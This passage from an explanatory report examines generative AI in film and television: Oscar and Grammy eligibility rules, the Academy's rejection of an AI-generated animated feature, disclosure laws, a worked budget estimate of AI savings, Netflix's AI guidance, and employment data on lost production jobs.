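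Elsewhere, a general rule from 2025 still applies, under which AI tools neither help nor harm a film's chances. Voters are supposed to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship", so a voter who thinks AI did most of the creative work may mark the film down. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* attributes the rule to the Academy's Science and Technology Council. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) confirms that the rule covers AI in effects.

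The acting rule clearly excludes a synthetic Joan. A March post on Tilly Norwood's Instagram account had said "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!", and NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* took the new wording to mean that Norwood couldn't win an Oscar. But eligibility depends on who performed, not on what the audience sees. If Eline van der Velden performed a Norwood role through performance capture and received the credit, van der Velden might have a case for a nomination.

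The replica of Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave* should fail the test, because Kilmer never performed the part. Brody's performance in *The Brutalist* would presumably pass, because he acted every scene and the software changed only some sounds. The published wording doesn't limit how much of a performance software can change.

"Human-authored" is just as vague. The script Nora wrote herself qualifies, but it's less clear whether a script would qualify if she kept forty pages of the studio's AI draft, because the announcement doesn't specify how much AI-written text is allowed. The writers' contract could treat her as the sole writer, and the Academy could still ask how much of the script she wrote.

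Rottenberg notes in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* that the Academy's 2025 guidance did not require filmmakers to disclose AI use. Under the new rules, the Academy may request more information about AI use and human authorship, but it still has to rely on suspicion to decide which films to ask about.

The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars* describes a much tougher system, in which producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" or face disqualification. The Academy's own announcement doesn't mention an affidavit, and neither do the reports by NPR and Rottenberg. TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process*, which reprints the Academy's list of changes, doesn't mention one either. That list is detailed enough to include the number of moderators allowed at a screening, so it would probably include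 a compulsory sworn statement. The Next Web also dates the announcement a day late. Some submission form might ask for a signature, but unless the Academy confirms the affidavit, it is best treated as an error.

### *Gods Don't Give Gifts* at the Academy

The first serious test of these rules came when Fable Studios submitted *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for best animated feature, a category that has no AI rule of its own. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) quotes the Academy's definition of an animated film, in which characters or objects get the illusion of life "by having movement created for them, by any human means".

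Fable's argument was reasonable because people planned the movements and chose the shots, and the film credits an animation lead. The counterargument is that planning a movement and choosing between attempts at it aren't the same as creating it. The Copyright Office takes a similar view of prompts.

In November, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences excluded a film made with generative AI from the Oscar race. El Khyat (2026), in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*, reports that the committee found it didn't meet the human requirements in the definition. The film is not among the 38 titles in the Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026). Its producer, Edward Saatchi, says AI was a creative tool and plans to appeal. Qué!'s *La primera película hecha con IA generativa se queda sin Oscar* (2026)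 also reported that Fable was preparing an appeal.

The Academy can reverse a rejection on appeal. Its animation branch first rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* (2022) because the film's artists had drawn over live-action footage. According to Cartoon Contender, the filmmakers replied that they had used the technique in less than 20% of the film, and only for the characters' outlines, and the Academy reversed its decision. Fable can't make the same defence, because AI generated every image in its film.

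I think the decision fits the definition, but the definition is inadequate because it doesn't say how much of the movement people must create. Pixar's *Elemental* used machine learning to style its fire characters, and it is clearly an animated film. If a future film mixed hand-posed characters with generated crowds, the branch would need something like its existing rule for live-action hybrids, which requires animation in at least 75% of the running time.

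The Academy does not count the film as animation, but it may still compete in other categories. El Khyat reports that Fable also entered it for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects. It has a human director, and its two writers are also human, so the script should satisfy the writing rule unless they used AI for that too. AI use does not disqualify a film from the visual effects award, but voters would have to decide how much credit belongs to the crew.

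Luminate's respondents were slightly more comfortable than not with AI in animation. The people who judge eligibility for the animation Oscar are mostly animators, who know far more about the craft than the public does but whose own work AI could replace.

The Academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, suggested in October that more rules may follow. In an interview with Variety, summarised in IT之家's *奥斯卡定调* (2026), she said the work must have a human-driven process at its core and the Academy has to face questions of copyright, transparency and disclosure.

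### The Grammys and Tribeca

The Grammys, the music industry's main awards, adopted a clearer rule earlier. Since 2023 the Recording Academy has allowed only human creators to win, and their contribution must be meaningful and relevant to the category. A song with an AI-generated vocal can compete for songwriting if a person wrote it, but not for performance. The Beatles' "Now and Then", made with software that separated John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape, won a Grammy in 2025. A similar rule for the Oscars would require people to have done the specific work each award recognizes. The Oscars' acting and writing rules already come close to that.

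Film festivals have more freedom than awards bodies because programmers choose films one at a time. They can show a film because it's interesting, without deciding how to classify it. Tribeca showed the AI-generated *Dreams of Violets* in 2026, the same year that the Academy's animators turned Fable away.

### Do viewers have a right to know?

Most disclosure laws have little effect on an ordinary ticket buyer. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, from August 2026 under its original timetable, but the rule is lighter for work that is evidently fictional or artistic. The maker only has to disclose that the work contains deepfakes, in a way that doesn't spoil it. A line in the closing credits might be enough, which viewers would see only after paying for and watching the film.

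New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires a notice in adverts that use them. It exempts adverts for films and series if the performer appears in the same way in the production itself. A trailer could therefore show a film's synthetic performer without a notice.

Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated video that might mislead people, including a notice at the start, as well as a hidden label in the file. YouTube asks uploaders to declare realistic AI-generated scenes, but not clearly unrealistic or animated video.

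If the label "AI" makes people like the same work less, as Haverals and Martin found, it also puts producers who disclose their use of AI at a disadvantage to those who don't. According to Inquisitr, London told The Hollywood Reporter that he doesn't want to hide the AI in his film, but that mentioning it "sucks all the air out of the room". Saatchi has been presenting the film to wary cinema owners as animation and as "human-made". That is partly true, but the strict scheme sponsored by the Mise En Scène Company would label the film "Generative AI".

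Makers have more reason to volunteer a label when no AI was involved. The credits of the horror film *Heretic* (2024) state that its makers used no generative AI, and those of the Apple series *Pluribus* (2025) say that humans made the show. The Authors Guild has offered American writers a "Human Authored" mark for their books since early 2025. These labels cost almost nothing to add, and the screen credits rely entirely on the makers' word.

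That isn't yet a market for certified human work, which would need somebody to check the claims and buyers willing to pay more for films that passed. There is no good evidence that viewers will pay more. Businesses have stronger reasons to want proof, because copyright, insurance and a screenplay Oscar can depend on it. Nora's dated drafts could matter more to the company that buys the ferry film than a "made by humans" credit would to anyone in the cinema.

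## What is AI doing to costs and jobs in screen production?

AI has made some shots much cheaper, but studios have published little evidence that it has cut the cost of whole films. American screen production has lost a large share of its jobs since 2022, mostly before AI video was good enough to replace anyone. AI may be adding to the losses now, but the official figures are too broad to isolate its effect.

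### Where a film's money goes

In *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, the film researcher Follows divided the spending in 107 real budgets into four groups. Writers, producers, directors and main actors took 16–26% of the money, and filming took 56–74%. Postproduction took 7–13%, and other costs, such as insurance and accounting, took 1–8%.

Digital effects are hard to place in these groups. Vitrina, a company that matches productions with suppliers, estimates in *VFX Budget Breakdown in 2026* that effects take up 15–25% of the budget for a film costing $20–60 million and 30–60% for a franchise blockbuster. Those shares wouldn't fit inside Follows's figure for postproduction, so either his budgets count much of the effects work under filming or Vitrina's estimates are high.

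You can work out what AI saves on a whole film by multiplying each part's share of the budget by the fraction AI saves there, then adding the results. The example below assumes the ferry film costs $20 million. Its budget is invented but fits both sources, and the assumed savings are deliberately generous.

| Part of the budget | Share | Cost | Saving on that part | Saving on the whole film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
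| Script | 3% | $600,000 | 50% | 1.5% |
| Director and producers | 8% | $1.6 million | None | 0% |
| Main cast | 12% | $2.4 million | 25% | 3% |
| Storyboards and previsualisation | 0.3% | $60,000 | 80% | 0.24% |
| The shoot | 46.7% | $9.34 million | 10% | 4.67% |
| Visual effects | 18% | $3.6 million | 50% | 9% |
| Editing, sound and music | 8% | $1.6 million | 20% | 1.6% |
| Insurance and other costs | 4% | $800,000 | None | 0% |
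| Total | 100% | $20 million | | About 20% |

The studio saves about $4 million, and nearly half of that comes from effects. Storyboard costs fall by the largest percentage in the table, but this saves only $48,000. Cutting them to zero would lower the film's cost by just 0.3%.

A good storyboard can save far more than it costs, though. If the ferry shoot lasts 40 days, it costs an average of $233,500 a day. If the artist's plan saves one day, that could cover the storyboard budget more than three times. A studio that replaces the artist to save $48,000 could easily lose that much if poor planning wastes a morning at sea.

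Two of the savings in the table, on the script and the cast, are doubtful. Under the union contracts, an AI draft doesn't reduce the screenwriter's minimum fee, and a studio usually has to pay an actor for the days a replica replaces. Without them, the total saving falls to about 15.5%. Morgan Stanley's estimate of almost a third looks hard to reach on a film like this one, because even with every other saving in the table, the shoot would have to become more than 30% cheaper.

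Computer animation is different because effects work makes up 65–80% of the budget, according to Vitrina. Halving the cost of that work would save 33–40% of the total budget.

The cost of the AI has to be subtracted from all these savings. AI usage took half the budget of *The Cully Hill Boys*, so generated footage isn't always close to free.

Cheaper effects also mean less paid work. Vitrina estimates that labour makes up 60–70% of a typical effects budget. To save $1.8 million on the ferry film's effects, the studio would have to cut at least $360,000 from wages, even if all the computing and software became free.

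Studios have good reason to want savings on this scale. S&P Global (2026) estimates that Paramount's eight films from 2025 will lose a combined $85.5 million. Two of them, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* and *The Running Man*, together cost $495.5 million to make. A 20% saving on those two films would have been about $99 million.

### What Netflix says it has saved

The best-known figure comes from Netflix's Ted Sarandos, who said on an investor call (Netflix, 2025) that AI tools had completed the building-collapse sequence in *El Eternauta* ten times faster than traditional effects could have. He gave no cost, but said the sequence wouldn't have been feasible on the show's budget without AI.

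The claim covers one sequence, whereas the studio CONTROL delivered around 200 effects shots for the series, according to Creative Bloq's *Netflix's new AI rules are a bit hypocritical*. If the production could never have afforded the building collapse without AI, then AI gave viewers a more spectacular scene rather than reducing the budget, and it probably didn't take that particular job from anyone.

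Sarandos also called the sequence the first finished footage from generative AI in a Netflix original. Cartoon Brew disputes this because Netflix Japan announced in January 2023 that it had used AI to make backgrounds for the short film *Dog and Boy*. Netflix Japan attributed this to a labour shortage in anime, so it didn't present that use as replacing available artists either.

*Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports a more recent claim that does include a cost. Sarandos said Netflix produced 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment* "twice as fast and at half the cost". If the documentary's five episodes average 50 minutes, this footage makes up about 7% of the series. Halving its cost would save about 3.5% of the whole budget if every minute cost the same. Historical battles cost more per minute than interviews, so the saving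 could be larger, but it would still be much less than half the budget.

Netflix measured both savings itself, and it has a stake in the result because it reportedly paid up to $600 million for Ben Affleck's film technology company, InterPositive, in March 2026. For the battles, "half the cost" presumably means half of an estimate of what the conventional method would have cost. That estimate may be sensible, but outsiders can't check it.

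Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that some productions would have had to leave out key shots and sequences without generative AI. It gives examples from India and Brazil as well as the American documentary. Sarandos expects the company to put most of its savings into more programmes, so Netflix could make many shots more cheaply without reporting lower content spending.

Estimates for the whole industry are much lower than Netflix's figures for single sequences. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* draws on interviews with more than 20 media leaders, who saw potential productivity gains of 5–10% in specific uses. McKinsey thinks AI could affect about $10 billion of American spending on original programmes in 2030, roughly a fifth of the total. If AI saved 10% of that, total spending would fall by about 2%.

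### Which uses Netflix approves

Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners in 2025. The guidance also applies to vendors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, so an effects company working on a Netflix series may have to follow it.

Willison (2025) quotes five conditions from Netflix's guidance. The output must not copy recognisable material that the production doesn't own. The AI tool must not store the production's material or train on it, and should run in a secure system where possible. The generated material must be temporary, and AI must not replace performances or union work without consent. A producer who meets all five conditions may only need to tell their Netflix contact about the planned use. A producer who doesn't meet one, or is unsure, has to ask for guidance and may need written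 approval.

For the ferry film, the rules would work roughly as follows.

| Use of AI | What the producer would need |
|---|---|
| Mood boards, concept sketches and storyboards | Usually just to tell Netflix |
| An incidental poster on the ferry's wall | Probably little oversight |
| The sea in the finished film | Written approval |
| The design of Ruth, or of the ferry itself | Approval, because both are central to the story |
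| A different delivery of Ruth's confession | Written approval, and care not to change the actor's intent |
| A digital replica of Ruth's actor | The actor's explicit, documented consent |
| A tool that trains on the footage | Netflix doesn't allow it |

Published summaries differ on the poster. Cartoon Brew lists incidental signs and posters among the low-risk uses, but ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* says that anything in the final product needs prior written approval, so a careful producer would ask first. Broadcast says the caution about performances also covers adjusting an actor's lips to match new audio.

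Netflix places the fewest restrictions on the AI uses that save the least money. A producer can generate storyboards fairly freely, which saves perhaps 0.2% of the budget, but needs permission to use AI for effects and performances, where the larger savings are. Netflix often grants that permission, since most of its AI work is in postproduction. The review mainly protects Netflix against lawsuits, leaks and union disputes, and doesn't limit how many artists a production can do without.

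One buyer's rules can affect much of the industry because American producers have few customers. McKinsey reports that seven buyers account for 84% of US content spending.

### Why Los Angeles lost a third of its film jobs

The table shows average yearly employment in film and sound recording. The Los Angeles figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026), and the California figures come from a matching series by the same bank.

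| Year | Los Angeles | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 149,900 | 172,300 |
| 2023 | 109,800 | 131,900 |
| 2024 | 109,600 | 131,500 |
| 2025 | 101,100 | 123,300 |

Los Angeles lost 48,800 jobs over these three years, 82% of them between 2022 and 2023. AI can't explain much of that loss, because AI video was still crude and writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023.

The strikes explain when the drop happened, but not why employment stayed low afterwards. To Vima's *L.A.'s Entertainment Economy Is Looking Like a Disaster Movie*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, attributes this mainly to Hollywood producing less. Streaming services ordered unusually many series early in the decade, then cut back. One production manager who had worked on 36 television series said it was her first year without a show since 1989.

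Some of the remaining work has also moved. The Washington Times (2026) reports that shoot days in Los Angeles fell 46%, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025. Crew members have worked 36% fewer hours since 2022. Studios have taken productions to Britain, Canada, Australia and Hungary, where labour is cheaper and tax incentives can cut costs by up to half, according to Particle News' *Los Angeles film and TV jobs plunge*. An incentive of that size is worth more to a producer than the AI savings in the ferry film's budget.

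If AI caused every job lost in Los Angeles in 2025, which is very unlikely, it would account for about 17% of the fall in jobs since 2022. However, AI could also have stopped some jobs from coming back after the strikes, and jobs that studios never advertised wouldn't show up in a comparison of yearly totals.

The national figures look similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) puts recent employment about 100,000 below its October 2022 peak. It notes that cinema jobs have been fairly stable since the summer of 2022, so the decline is in production. The industry had 337,400 jobs in March 2026, down 3.8% from 350,700 a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026).

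Employees in the industry averaged 25.0 hours a week in June 2026 and 24.2 in September, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The average is low partly because it includes part-time cinema staff. Four months of data are too few to distinguish a trend from ordinary variation.

Britain also had a slump, even though it attracts American productions. Bectu, the British crew union, surveyed more than 4,000 film and television workers in February 2024 and found that 68% were out of work. In July the figure was still 52%. The surveys are now old, and people without work may have been more likely to respond, but the results make it hard to argue that American jobs had simply moved to Britain.

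The clearest sign of AI replacing people would be fewer workers on each production, especially in jobs such as effects and dubbing. The official figures can't show this because they count ushers and effects artists in the same industry total. They also miss many freelancers.

### What the 2024 forecast got right

The most widely quoted forecast of AI's effect on these jobs is CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), which the Animation Guild hosts on its website. It predicted that AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. Of these, 118,500 were in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of the 555,000 jobs the report counted in those fields.

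CVL surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023 and combined their expectations with earlier research on which tasks generative AI could affect. It counted a job as disrupted if AI was likely to affect enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If AI changed half of each of two jobs and a studio merged them into one, both would count as disrupted, but only one would be lost. The count of 118,500 disrupted jobs is therefore not a forecast of how many people will be out of work.

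The forecast's figure for California was 39,500 film, television and animation jobs. California's employment in film and sound recording fell by 8,600 from all causes between 2023 and 2025. The two counts cover different sets of employers, and the forecast period had another year left, but so far the figure looks much too high as a prediction of job losses.

The national fall of about 100,000 jobs is closer to CVL's number, but only by coincidence, because most of those jobs had gone before CVL published its forecast.

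CVL's executives were better at predicting which work AI would affect. About a third expected it to displace sound editors and 3D modellers within three years, while only 15% said the same of storyboard artists and animators. Netflix's heavy use of AI in postproduction roughly fits that prediction. Forty-four percent expected AI to produce convincing foreign-language dubbing, which it can now do in some cases.

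In a 2023 survey, three-quarters of respondents said AI tools had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division. This finding deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the tools were far weaker then and "supported" could cover almost any link between AI and a cut that managers wanted to make anyway.

### Would cheaper films mean more films?

People who are optimistic about jobs argue that if AI makes films cheaper, studios will make more of them. Total employment is the number of films multiplied by the labour each one needs. If AI cuts labour per film by 30%, output has to rise by about 43% to keep employment level (1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43), and if AI halves the labour, output has to double.

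Reinvesting the savings wouldn't be enough to keep employment level. Wages make up 30–40% of a typical budget, according to *The Wage Breakdown*, published by the payroll company GreenSlate. If wages are 40% of the budget, a 30% cut in labour makes a film only 12% cheaper. A studio that spent all its savings on more films could make about 14% more of them, but would still need 20% less labour in total. To keep the same amount of labour, it would have to raise its total spending by about 26%.

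History gives the optimists some support. McKinsey notes that television and home video created new demand for programmes, and that computer effects eventually raised film budgets. Modern films also credit many effects artists, which would have been hard to predict from early computer animation.

But people have limited time to watch. McKinsey expects viewing time to level off and American spending on original programmes to fall by 2% a year, before counting any effect of AI. Netflix reported that viewing rose by just 2% in the first half of 2026. If studios made 43% more films while viewing barely grew, most films would have fewer viewers and earn less.

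### Microdramas in China

Chinese microdramas are a good test of whether cheaper production can create enough new work, because they are where it seems most likely to do so. These serials, which have very short vertical episodes for phones, cost little to make and quickly found an enormous audience. Industry estimates put their revenue at about 37 billion yuan in 2023 and 50 billion in 2024, more than Chinese cinemas took in 2024.

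However, the savings are much larger than 30%. CreativeFitting storyboarded its episodes more than six times as fast with AI, so it would have to make more than six times as many episodes to need the same hours of storyboarding. Revenue grew by about 35% in 2024, mostly before AI production had spread widely.

Growth in output can also help some workers without helping others. Suppose a producer films 100 serials a year with actors and a crew, then doubles its output but makes half of the new total with AI. It still films 100 serials, so the crew's work is unchanged, while writers and editors have more work. If output rises by only 50% and half is still made with AI, the producer films 75 serials and the crew loses a quarter of its work, even though total output has grown.

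The Chinese boom is therefore good evidence that demand for cheap drama can grow very fast. But revenue estimates don't include how many people each kind of serial employs, so we can't tell from them whether this growth has replaced the work AI takes away.

### How would future supervisors learn?

CVL expects entry-level jobs to be the most vulnerable, and warns that losing them would leave fewer qualified people for senior posts over the next 10 to 20 years. This could happen even if total employment did not fall.

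On the ferry film, a junior effects artist might spend a week tracing the outline of Ruth's wet hair, frame by frame, so that the supervisor can put a new sea behind it. The work is tedious, and software can already do much of it. But the junior learns from it which edges make a shot look false, and hears why the supervisor rejects a version. A supervisor who turns down thirty generated seas probably learned to judge them by making such shots by hand for years.

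The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a studio needs two new supervisors a year, and one junior in five reaches that level after ten years. It has to hire ten juniors a year. If AI lets it manage with four, the studio saves six salaries a year from the start, and for a decade it still promotes people from the larger groups it hired earlier. After that, it gets fewer than one new supervisor a year. A studio that cuts its juniors now is betting that AI will also have reduced the need for supervisors by then.

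No single studio has much reason to prevent the shortage. Effects artists often move between companies from film to film, so a studio may pay to train someone who later becomes a supervisor at a rival. This mattered less in the past because juniors did work that the studio needed anyway.

AI also gives beginners a way to learn that earlier assistants didn't have. Someone who makes a whole film alone, as the maker of *DreadClub* did, gets to make decisions that an assistant might wait years to make. This may well produce good directors, but it is less likely to teach beginners how to work in a crew, and it doesn't introduce them to people who might hire them. CVL points out that beginners from less affluent backgrounds depend most on entry-level jobs for those contacts.

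If juniors' work no longer covers the cost of their training, somebody has to pay for it directly. The new American writers' contract funds a little training by keeping more television writers employed during filming. In Britain, productions already contribute to training funds run by ScreenSkills, typically 0.5% of their British budget up to a cap. At that rate, ignoring the cap, the ferry film would pay $100,000, a fortieth of what AI saves in the example. That might employ two trainees for a year.
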